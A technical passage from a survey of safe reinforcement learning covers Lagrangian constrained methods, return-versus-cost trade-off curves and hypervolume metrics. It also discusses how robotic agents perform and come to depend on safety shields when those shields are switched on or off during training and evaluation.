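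Knowing the right λ is not enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between three zones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two zones and as much as possible in the third. If the weights on both requirements are 1, every policy earns the same score. With almost any other weights, the agent spends either half its time in the third zone or all its time in one of the others, which breaks a requirement. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) likewise warns against turning a constrained problem into an ordinary one by fixing λ, even at its optimal value.

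Adjusting λ during training doesn't remove the difficulty. In the three-zone task, the weights rose and fell around 1, and the policy flipped between extremes. The agent met its requirements on average over time, but no single policy did. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the saved policy may always send the delivery robot along the short route. If cost keeps crossing the limit late in training, engineers should save several policies and test a mixture of them.

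### Eight measured curves

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) contains the most thorough set of measured curves, covering eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks, a simple wheeled robot called Point circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forwards as fast as they can under a speed limit.

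For each of eight tasks, the study trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each value was run with 10 seeds for 35 million steps per seed, and return and cost were averaged over the last 5% of training. The study also tested three ways of setting λ for a given limit, at two limits per task. That makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. A curve for one task takes 250 runs, or roughly 5,750 core-hours, which may explain why most papers report a single limit.

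The curves have three shapes. On PointCircle1, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20 and then barely rises. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

Testing at a single limit gives a poor picture of how much return an agent loses to safety constraints. With the standard Lagrangian update, which Spoor and colleagues call gradient ascent, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return on PointGoal1 from 22.83 to 6.62, a drop of 71%. The same change left the return on PointCircle1 at about 42. Tests run only at 25 would not have revealed this difference between the tasks.

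None of the three methods kept the cost on PointGoal1 within the limit of 25, so part of the drop came from removing excess cost. The PointCircle1 result doesn't fit well with a curve that is steep below 20. The steep part may begin below 10, and the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied may have blurred the bend in the curve.

The values of λ read off the curves show the same pattern. Lowering the cost limit from 25 to 10 required raising λ from 2.31 to 4.67 on PointGoal1, but only from 0.80 to 1.07 on PointCircle1. These values aren't slopes in the original units of return and cost, because the software rescales the two training signals to have equal influence at λ = 1. To get the slope in those units, an engineer has to divide the difference in return between neighbouring points by the difference in cost.

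The three ways of setting λ were a fixed value read from the sweep, gradient ascent, and a PID update. PID is a rule from control engineering that can respond to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate at which cost is rising, although Spoor and colleagues turned off the last of these. No method was best throughout, and the best method could change with the limit even on the same task. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, PID had the highest return on Ant at a limit of 25, and gradient ascent had the highest at 400. On HalfCheetah, PID was best at 25 and the fixed value was best at 400. These rankings are uncertain because the standard deviations are large. For example, the fixed value's return on HalfCheetah at 400 was 4,089 ± 1,972. The rankings are still good evidence that testing an update rule at one limit isn't enough to call it superior.

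Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its curve:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

The usual limit of 25 isn't in the list. The recommendations suit comparisons between algorithms, but someone with a real robot should test at the limit the robot has to meet and at a few limits on either side.

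### Why a measured curve is only a lower bound

Every measured point belongs to a policy that exists, so the true curve must pass through it or above it (apart from sampling error). How far above is usually unknown. The gradient-ascent results on the running tasks show that the gap can be large:

| Task | Return at limit 25 (cost) | Return at limit 400 (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 (25) | 1,683 (358) |
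| Walker2d | 3,128 (23) | 3,400 (382) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 (22) | 2,940 (315) |
| Ant | 3,387 (28) | 2,727 (323) |

Loosening a limit can't reduce the best achievable return, yet Ant's average return fell by 660, and Hopper incurred 14 times as much cost without a higher return. At least these two points, at the limit of 400, must therefore lie well below the true curve.

Another check is whether the curve is concave. The true curve can't be steep, then flatter, then steep again, as the measured Hopper curve is. If it were, an operator could beat the flatter part by alternating between a policy from its left end and a higher-cost one from the far right. Some of the odd shape may be noise or smoothing, and the rest is probably due to agents not learning the best possible policies. Drawing straight lines over any dents gives a better estimate of what is achievable without further training.

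The learning algorithm also affects the curve. Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle1 sweep with SAC, using 15 values of λ and five seeds, and got a worse curve than with PPO. Someone who had tried only SAC would have overestimated how much safety reduces return on this task. The best available estimate of the true curve combines the points from every algorithm tried.

Measured curves can be worse than a policy that does nothing. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, plotted return against the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes instead of the average over all episodes. Their 17 points for PointGoal1 came from an unconstrained agent and several kinds of constraint at different strengths. As the constraints became stronger, return fell towards zero, but the worst-episode cost stayed above about 130, far over the limit of 25. A robot that stood still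 would have earned about as little return as the most constrained agents and should have had almost no cost. The failure therefore reflects the training methods, and a useful policy might still be able to meet the limit.

The same study shows why the choice of cost measure matters. One CPO result on PointGoal1 had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It would appear safe on a plot of average cost but far over the limit on a plot of worst-episode cost. On two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, several methods brought the worst-episode cost within the limit without a collapse in return.

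### Checking a floor and a limit together

On the plot, a performance floor *F* is a horizontal line and a cost limit *d* is a vertical line. Acceptable policies lie above the first and to the left of the second. If a measured point lies inside that region by more than its error, the two requirements are compatible, and the engineer already has an agent that meets both.

If no point lies in that corner, a line between two points may still cross it. Suppose a λ sweep has found the delivery robot's two extreme policies, and the owner wants a return of at least 7.5 with at most 0.05 expected collisions. Neither policy qualifies, but the line between them reaches a return of 8 at 0.05 expected collisions. The robot can therefore meet both requirements by taking the short route on 37.5% to 50% of trips, chosen at random. An owner who rules out random choices can use only the points.

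If neither the points nor the lines reach the corner, the check is inconclusive, because the true curve may be higher. Proving that the requirements conflict takes an upper bound, and the Lagrangian provides one. For any λ of zero or more,

$$R(d)\;\le\;\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big]+\lambda d$$

A policy within the limit has λ*J_c*(π) ≤ λ*d*, so its return can't exceed the right-hand side. For the delivery robot at *d* = 0.05, setting λ to 30 gives a bound of 7 + 1.5 = 8.5, so the contract's floor of 8.5 is still just possible. Setting λ to 40 lowers the bound to 6 + 2 = 8, which rules it out. Paternain and colleagues' result implies that the best choice of λ makes the bound equal to the highest return possible within the limit, as long as some policy's cost is strictly below the limit.

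However, the bound requires the true maximum over all policies. In a large task, an engineer can only substitute the best trained agent, so the calculated "bound" could be lower than what a better agent would achieve. A floor far above every measured curve is probably out of reach, but anyone planning to cancel a project for that reason should first try another algorithm or longer training.

### Comparing methods at the same cost

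A new method with a lower cost and a lower return than an old one may be better, or it may behave exactly as the old method would under a tighter limit. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report such results in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, A-Lag, had a lower average cost than its predecessor in all five test environments, but a lower final return in four of them. In those four, we can't tell from the averages alone which method is better.

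The remedy is to compare returns at the same cost. The engineer draws the old method's curve, finds its return at the new method's cost, and compares the two returns. The new method improves the trade-off if it lies above the old curve, since any point on the curve is a trade-off the old method could already reach. The three-limit sweep in the racing study was meant for this comparison. If the old method has too few points to draw a curve, the engineer can rerun it at lower limits until its cost matches the new method's.

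Comparing methods at equal return also works, and suits owners who have a fixed performance floor. Tetteh and Fleming found three Lagrangian-style methods on PointGoal1 with nearly equal returns, between 25.4 and 25.7. Their average costs were also close, at 47 to 52, but their averages over the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 134. All three methods were far over the cost limit of 25, so the comparison shows which is least unsafe, but none is acceptable.

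### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers in multi-objective learning often summarize a curve with a single number, its hypervolume. Each policy dominates every combination of higher cost and lower return than its own. With two goals, the hypervolume is the total area that a set of policies dominates, out to a chosen reference point.

That reference point can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose method A finds the delivery robot's two extreme policies, at (0, 6) and (0.1, 10), while method B finds only the best safe policy, at (0.05, 8).

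| Reference point (cost, return) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.11, 5) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| (0.20, 5) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| (0.11, 0) | 0.70 | 0.48 |

B wins with the first reference point, and A wins if the reference moves to a higher cost or a lower return. For an owner with a cost limit of 0.05 and a return floor of 7, B's policy is acceptable and neither of A's is, unless the owner mixes A's two policies, but the scores don't show this. Placing the reference point at the cost limit makes things worse, because B's policy sits exactly on the limit, so the area it dominates has no width and its score is zero.

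*Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises choosing a reference point that is a lower bound on every goal, but many points meet that condition. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a more definite rule, which different laboratories can at least reproduce. The rule is to generate random solutions, keep the undominated ones, and place the reference point a tenth of their range beyond their worst value on each goal.

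Another precaution is to repeat the calculation with several reference points. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used two for a simulated lunar lander with five goals. Its new method's hypervolume was about eight times the baseline's with one reference point and about five times with the other, so the choice changed the size of the lead but not the ranking.

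Expected utility doesn't need a reference point. It takes the weighted score of the best policy for each of many possible weightings of the goals, then averages those scores. But like a λ sweep, it can miss intermediate policies. Adding B's policy to A's would not raise A's expected utility, because one of A's extremes scores at least as well under every weighting. For a safety decision, the return at the required cost limit is easier to interpret than either summary.

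### Policies that accept a new limit

Drawing a curve by retraining takes hundreds of runs, and an owner whose limit changes has to train again. Several methods avoid this by giving the policy an extra input that controls how cautiously it acts.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multipliers themselves as the input. The agent trains with many values of λ. In operation, the usual update keeps adjusting λ, so the policy keeps switching and the long-run averages meet the required levels. Those levels appear only in the update, so in principle an operator could change them without retraining. In a test that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four zones, all 100 runs met every requirement.

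Other methods take the cost limit as the input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains one policy on recorded data and runs it at several limits without retraining. *CORMA* (2026) attempts the same for tasks with several limits at once, including combinations that never occurred in training.

Setting a cost limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within it. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examined a constrained decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded episodes to choose actions suited to a target return and a target cost. Its cost overshot the target on some tasks and fell far below it on others. Their method, PLS (provably lifetime safe reinforcement learning), searches for targets that produce the results the owner wants, without changing the network.

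PLS starts with one pair of targets known to be safe. It runs the policy, records the actual return and cost, and fits a Gaussian process to each. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts results for untried targets and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. PLS tries a new pair only if even a pessimistic prediction puts the cost within the limit. Each trial reduces the uncertainty and usually lets PLS treat more pairs as safe. Once further exploration would add little information, PLS looks for the highest return among the safe pairs. If the statistical assumptions hold, every pair it tries meets the limit on expected cost with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, where the operator chooses Δ.

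With a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and it had the highest return of any safe method on seven of them. The most informative comparison is with the plain transformer, which had the same network design and training settings. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, the plain transformer incurred 2.23 times the permitted cost. PLS reduced this to 0.77 times the limit, while return on the benchmark's scale fell from 0.47 to 0.41. On Hopper, the plain transformer was too cautious, incurring 12% of the permitted cost for a return of 0.68, while PLS incurred 42% for a return of 0.83.

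A new limit requires another search over two numbers on the live system, which is far less work than retraining. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may occur during this search when the statistical model is inaccurate. They also prove only that PLS finds nearly the best targets for the network it has. If the network learned poorly from its data, the whole curve it can reach will lie below the true one, whatever targets are chosen.

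A-Lag corrects the policy's actions instead of its targets. The network predicts the immediate cost of each possible action, and A-Lag multiplies that action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the probabilities. It starts λ at zero and applies the usual Lagrangian update after each episode. This needs no separate search, but the first episode runs without correction. The prediction covers only the next step, so A-Lag doesn't penalise an action that is harmless now but leads to a collision ten steps later.

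## Testing an agent with its shield on and off

Each point on a trade-off curve describes an agent combined with its safety mechanism. If the mechanism is a shield, an engineer can switch it on or off separately for training and evaluation, which gives four results for the same task. Comparing them shows how much the shield lowers the agent's return when in use, how much of that loss the agent can recover by training with the shield, and whether the agent can still do its job if the shield fails.

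### Two switches, four results

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured all four. They trained PPO agents to fly a simulated drone around a figure-eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. Their shield uses a model of the drone to predict its motion 20 steps ahead. If a proposed action would leave no safe path, the shield makes the smallest change to the action that restores one. The permitted region is 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so even a perfect agent has to fly slightly inside the figure-eight in places.

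| | Evaluated without the shield | Evaluated with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the shield | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| Trained with the shield | 31.2 | 214.1 |

The owner would run the shield-trained agent with its shield on, so the performance loss in deployment is 222.1 − 214.1 = 8.0. An owner who can't retrain has to add the shield to an already trained agent, which makes the loss 222.1 − 200.2 = 21.9. Training with the shield therefore reduces the loss by 13.9 points.

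The agent trained with a shield drops from 214.1 to 31.2 when the shield is removed. An agent depends on its shield if it needs the shield to be safe and successful. Dependence doesn't add to the performance loss while the shield is running, but it matters a lot if the shield can fail or someone plans to remove it. For an owner who wants a shield only as a training aid, the relevant comparison is 222.1 against 31.2, and here training with the shield made performance much worse.

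The three high averages have standard deviations of 14 to 17, so the loss of 8.0 is uncertain, while the drop to 31.2 is far too large to be noise. The two rows also differ in more than the shield, because the shielded agents received a penalty for each correction and began training episodes only from states the shield had certified as safe.

### 880 agents and four kinds of shield

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run-time assurance is another name for a shield, and an ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They trained 880 agents, using 10 random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training method. They then evaluated each agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

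One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. It started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that tightened as it approached. The agents learned with PPO or SAC, in one of five ways:

- with no shield and no safety penalty;
- with no shield, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit;
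- with a shield and no penalty;
- with a shield and a penalty for each step on which it intervened;
- with a shield whose corrected action replaced the agent's own in the training data.

The four shields combine two ways of judging an action with two ways of changing it. An explicit shield checks the action against a safe region computed in advance, while an implicit one simulates whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe after the action. If the action is unsafe, a simplex shield hands control to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change needed to make the action safe. The docking tasks used all four shields, and the pendulum used only the implicit simplex.

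These are the docking success rates of PPO agents that trained with a shield:

| Task and shield | No penalty, shield on | No penalty, shield off | Penalty, shield on | Penalty, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2D, explicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
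| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 3D, explicit ASIF | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In 2D docking with the implicit simplex, the success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when the researchers removed the shield from agents trained without a penalty for using it. In 3D docking, penalised agents succeeded about as often without the same shield (0.92) as with it (0.89). On the pendulum, penalised and unpenalised PPO agents succeeded every time, with or without the shield. Letting the pendulum fall too far ended the episode, so those agents already had an incentive to stay safe.

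Hamilton and colleagues say that dependence can arise only in agents that train with a shield. Their appendix makes that doubtful for the implicit simplex in 2D. Agents trained with neither the shield nor a penalty for speeding docked 73% of the time with the shield on and 27% with it off. That drop of about 47 percentage points is not much smaller than the 58-point drop for agents that trained with the shield. Agents that trained without a shield but with the speeding penalty docked about 92% of the time either way. Much of the shield-trained agents' drop to 34% therefore probably comes from the missing penalty. The case for dependence is stronger with the two ASIF shields, where removing the shield lowered the success rate by about 75 points for shield-trained agents and by less than 30 for the others.

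An agent can also keep succeeding without its shield while behaving unsafely. With the explicit simplex in 2D, the unpenalised agents docked almost as often without the shield, but they broke a safety limit on 155 of an average 230 steps. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this type of shield because agents trained with it tend not to depend on it. That holds for how often these agents docked, but they still needed something to slow them down.

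The result in the last row of the table has a different cause. Agents that trained without a shield, but with a penalty for violations, docked 80% of the time in 3D. With the implicit ASIF switched on, they docked 3% of the time, and the shield intervened on every step. The shield was evidently far too restrictive for the task. The three groups that trained with it had the same average episode length, 727.08 steps, which suggests that the shield controlled the spacecraft and the agents' choices had little effect.

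PPO did badly when the shield's action was put into its training data, with docking success between 0 and 3%. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms like PPO need to learn from the action they proposed, even when the shield executes a different one. The SAC agents rarely docked under any arrangement, partly because the task's designers had chosen its reward values with PPO in mind. The SAC success rates are therefore little help in judging whether those agents depended on the shield.

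Hamilton and colleagues judged training methods by how well the agents did with the shield off, so they preferred training without a shield and penalising violations. For an owner who will keep the shield on, performance with the shield on is more relevant. In 2D with the explicit ASIF, agents trained with only the penalty succeeded 68% of the time with the shield on, compared with 93% for agents trained with the shield and a penalty, and 96% for agents trained with the shield alone.

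### Why agents come to depend on a shield

Suppose a delivery robot's shield caps its speed at 1 metre per second near a corner. The robot drives at 1 and earns the same reward whether it proposes 1.2 or 3, so training doesn't favour the nearly safe proposal. If someone removes the shield, a robot that learned to propose 1.2 takes the corner slightly too fast, while one that learned to propose 3 crashes.

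*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses shields that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Such a shield can replace a range of unsafe actions with the same safe one, which the paper calls action aliasing, and the paper proves that those unsafe actions then all have the same value to the agent. The learning algorithm improves a policy by following the slope of that value, but across this range the slope is zero in the direction that leads back to safety. Aliasing can reduce performance with the shield on as well. In the paper's small drone example, the policy still proposed an unsafe action after 50 updates, and the corrected action wasn't the best safe one.

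A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r'_t=r_t-w\,\lVert \tilde a_t-a_t\rVert^2$$

where *ã* is the action the agent proposes, *a* is the action the shield executes and *w* is a weight. With *w* = 1, proposing 1.2 costs the robot 0.04 and proposing 3 costs it 4, so it has a slope to follow. A fixed penalty for every intervention, which is what Hamilton and colleagues used, discourages both proposals equally. That may be one reason why their penalty reduced dependence in 2D docking without removing it.

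The weight matters, as the drone experiment shows:

| Penalty weight | Return with the shield | Return without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a penalty weight of 10, the average return is the same with and without the shield, but the standard deviation is 14 with it and 50 without it. At a weight of 100, the agents are steadier without the shield, but they lose about 12 points of return with it on. The penalty changes what the agent maximises. An agent that acts partly at random will sometimes cross the safety boundary, so a heavy penalty probably teaches it to keep an unnecessarily wide margin. At every weight, the agents broke some safety limits once the shield was off.

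Action aliasing also suggests why dependence might vary by seed. If training doesn't favour safe proposals, then the agent's proposals depend on its initial network weights and early experience. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that dependence is a matter of chance, citing the large standard deviations in their results. But the standard deviations of the success rates don't support that conclusion. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so an average of 0.34 always comes with a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, which is the figure they report. It would be the same whether a third of the seeds always docked or every seed docked a third of the time. Separate results for each seed would settle the question.

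### What other studies confirm and change

Two other studies, on quite different tasks, also found that agents came to depend on their shields. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) paused training every 10,000 steps and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. Agents trained without a shield clearly did better and had fewer violations than those trained with one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents rely too heavily on a shield that is suddenly removed, and proposes applying it with a probability that falls gradually during training. The agent then begins to experience the consequences of its own unsafe actions, so this method suits hazards that are unfortunate but not disastrous.

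The drone results showed that an agent can also perform worse with a shield it did not train with. On a real drone with the shield on, agents that had trained without it and without penalties averaged 263.5 out of a possible 375, while the best shield-trained agents averaged 316.1. But agents that had trained without the shield and paid a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so an ordinary penalty provided most of the improvement on this simpler task.

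Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found a larger gap in a contest between four-legged robots. An attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, a defender tries to stop it, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They added a shield to agents already trained with four standard safe training methods. For the method that ends a training episode at the first violation, the win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and the share of safe games barely changed (69.7% to 69.1%). The agents kept proposing unsafe actions, so the shield kept interrupting them. Agents trained with the shield won 77.5% of their games.

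In a symmetric version, where both robots attack, adding the shield made all four methods safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. A late shield therefore doesn't always reduce performance, and for one method it raised the win rate even in the attack-and-defence game. Wu and colleagues report their own agents only with the shield on, so their results don't measure dependence. Oh and colleagues likewise assume that the shield stays on in both training and use in their proof that a perfect shield has no restrictiveness.

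### Counting what the shield does

Return and success don't show how hard the shield is working. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the shield changes the agent's action, and the mean correction is the average size of those changes:

$$\text{intervention rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\tilde a_t\neq a_t],\qquad
\text{mean correction}=\frac{\sum_t\lVert\tilde a_t-a_t\rVert}{\sum_t\mathbf 1[\tilde a_t\neq a_t]}$$

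If a shield hands control to a backup controller, engineers should also count the steps taken under backup control, because when their share is high, the score mostly reflects the backup controller's performance. Engineers can detect rapid switching between the agent and the shield, known as chattering, by measuring how quickly the executed actions change from step to step. In the drone simulation, training with the shield reduced this measure from 16.4 to 7.5.

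Time to finish the task can show a loss that doesn't appear in the success rate, since a shielded robot may complete every delivery but take twice as long. The measurement should include only successful episodes, because failure can end an episode early. In 2D docking without the explicit simplex, one group of PPO agents averaged 18 steps per episode because they failed every time.

A shield that rarely intervenes can still cause a large performance loss. If the delivery robot trains with the shield that bans the short route, it learns to propose the long route every time. Its intervention rate is then zero, even though the ban lowers its best safe return from 8 to 6. A robot that proposes the short route on every trip needs only one correction, at the start. That correction determines the whole route, but on a trip of 500 steps it amounts to an intervention rate of 0.2%.

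The docking results include both kinds of mismatch. One group of SAC agents in 3D triggered the explicit simplex only 0.59 times in an average of 984 steps and never docked. A group of PPO agents in 2D triggered the explicit ASIF on 199 of 512 steps but still docked 93% of the time, because most of the ASIF's corrections were small. Intervention measures help explain a performance loss, but establishing its size requires comparing returns or success rates.

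### Removing the override and the penalty together

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose both a control action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save communication and computing, but the system can become unstable before the next update. If the shield predicts too large a tilt, it switches to a backup controller and the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points of reward.

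When they removed the override and its penalty together, the average interval became shorter on three systems:

| System | Override and penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The quadrotor also drifted about three times as far by the paper's measure. A more complex 3D quadrotor was an exception, because its interval stayed at about 0.31 seconds without the shield, but its roll deviation roughly doubled. The 3D quadrotor result comes from a single seed, and the other three results come from three seeds each.

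Haroon and colleagues conclude that the shield is essential. Their experiment shows that the override and penalty together helped, but it can't separate their effects. The override may have kept the agent in states where long intervals are worth learning, or the penalty may have taught it to avoid dangerous tilts. The override probably gave little direct help during evaluation, since it acted on fewer than 2% of steps on all three systems.

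Another experiment comes close to separating the override's effect from the penalty's. It replaced the override with an adjustable penalty on the same predicted tilt, and the average intervals were 0.304, 0.149 and 0.188 seconds. That is slightly better than having neither on the pendulum, and slightly worse on the other two systems. This is weak evidence that the override matters, but the penalty also differed from the original, so the comparison doesn't isolate the override's effect. A proper test would train one group of agents with only the override and another with only the original penalty, then evaluate both with the override on and off.

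### What to hold equal

Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published comparisons using the original code and found that the safe methods often had an easier problem to solve. Once they made the conditions equal, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Anyone running the four-way test should therefore check the following:

- Use the same start states for every agent, in training as well as evaluation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues evaluated all their agents from the same 100 safe states, but only some agents trained from certified starts, and that change improved return by itself.
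- End episodes under the same rule. If a simulation carries on after a crash, the unshielded agent has to learn what to do with a wrecked vehicle, a problem the shielded agent rarely faces.
- Score every agent on the same reward terms, preferably the task reward alone, even if their training penalties differ. Hamilton and colleagues left safety penalties in their evaluation returns. With the explicit simplex in 2D, two groups that docked 85% and 88% of the time therefore have returns of −22.5 and 2.1.
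- Give every agent the same number of training steps and the same size of network, as Oh and colleagues did, and report the computing time as well. In the drone simulation, a training step took 11.6 milliseconds with the shield and 2.3 without.
- Spend the same effort on tuning. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several violation penalties for the agents that trained without a shield, the best one raised their shielded return from 200.2 to 210.3. The advantage of training with the shield shrank from 13.9 points to 3.8.

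## When a shield lowers performance and when it does not

Comparing an agent's return with a shield on and off measures how much return the agent loses with that shield, but not whether a better shield would have avoided the loss. Oh and colleagues proved that if the safety requirement is a ban on failures, an agent with a perfect shield, which they call a perfect safety filter, loses only the return that the ban itself makes unavoidable.

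### What a perfect filter guarantees

Any shield has to keep the agent out of states from which failure is unavoidable, such as driving too fast towards a cliff. Let Ω\* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, and call an action safe if every state it might lead to is also in Ω\*. A perfect filter φ leaves safe actions alone and replaces each unsafe one with a safe one:

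$$
\phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s),\qquad \phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ otherwise}
$$

*A*_safe(*s*) is the set of safe actions in state *s*. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary learning problem in which no action it proposes can cause a failure. They prove that if a policy comes within ε of the best return in this filtered environment, the same policy with the filter on comes within ε of the best safe policy's return in the real environment.

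The proof first compares two equations for the best achievable value *V* of a state:

$$
\max_{a\in A}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]
=\max_{b\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]
$$

The left side describes the filtered environment, and the right side describes the real environment with the agent restricted to safe actions. They are equal because, as *a* runs through all actions, φ(*s*,*a*) runs through exactly the safe ones. Discounting guarantees that only one function *V* can equal this maximum in every state, so the best values in the two environments are the same. The restriction excludes no safe policy, because an unsafe action might take the agent out of Ω\*, where no policy can rule out failure. The filtered environment is the real one with the filter installed, so a policy has the same value in the filtered environment as it has when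 run through the filter in the real one, and it falls short of the best value by the same amount.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and never changes.
- Every episode starts in Ω\*, so there must be states from which an agent can be certain of avoiding failure.
- The dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm gets close to the best policy in the filtered environment.
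- The filter stays on after training.

The second assumption excludes many real hazards. If a drone always has a one-in-a-billion chance of a motor failure that brings it down, Ω\* is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. On the fourth assumption, Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm proven to converge on ordinary discounted problems also converges with the filter on, if it still explores enough. Agents that use large neural networks rarely have such a proof.

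The comparison is with the best safe policy rather than the unconstrained optimum. A perfect filter bans the delivery robot's short route, so a fully trained robot earns a return of 6, the most any collision-free policy can earn but 4 below the unconstrained optimum. If the owner would accept 0.05 expected collisions per trip, 2 of those 4 are lost only because the filter is stricter than the owner needs.

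### Two tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled robot from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds per method. One task was the circle inside a square wall described earlier, and the other was driving to a fixed goal among four pillars. The exact method for computing a perfect filter doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and this robot has at least 40 sensor readings, so the researchers built two approximate filters around a learned backup policy. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy for up to 100 steps, and accepts the action only if the robot can stop without a violation.

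The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or plain SAC. On the goal task, agents with either filter ended with about the same return as plain SAC, probably because the shortest path often avoids the pillars. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned a higher return than both plain SAC and the agent with the value-based filter. Two perfect filters would allow the same best return, so the gap between the filtered agents must come from errors in a filter or from incomplete learning.

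CPO learned much more slowly. On the goal task, it needed more than the shared budget of 100,000 steps to catch up. On the circle task, it earned almost no reward in 150,000 steps. Even after it converged, it only matched plain SAC and the value-based filter.

That comparison favours the filters in two ways. The backup policy trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times the number allotted to the task itself, and the results leave out both those steps and any violations during them. An owner can fairly ignore this when reusing one filter for many tasks, but not when using it for a single task. CPO's network also had only 64 units per hidden layer, compared with 256 in the SAC networks, although the main text describes their capacity as identical.

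### How real shields lose return

A shield with a conservative model intervenes earlier than necessary. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so a perfect shield would let it keep its speed until it is 10 metres from an obstacle. A shield that assumes braking at only 4 metres per second squared would intervene at 12.5 metres. The extra 2.5 metres lower the return only if the car could have earned more reward by driving through them at full speed.

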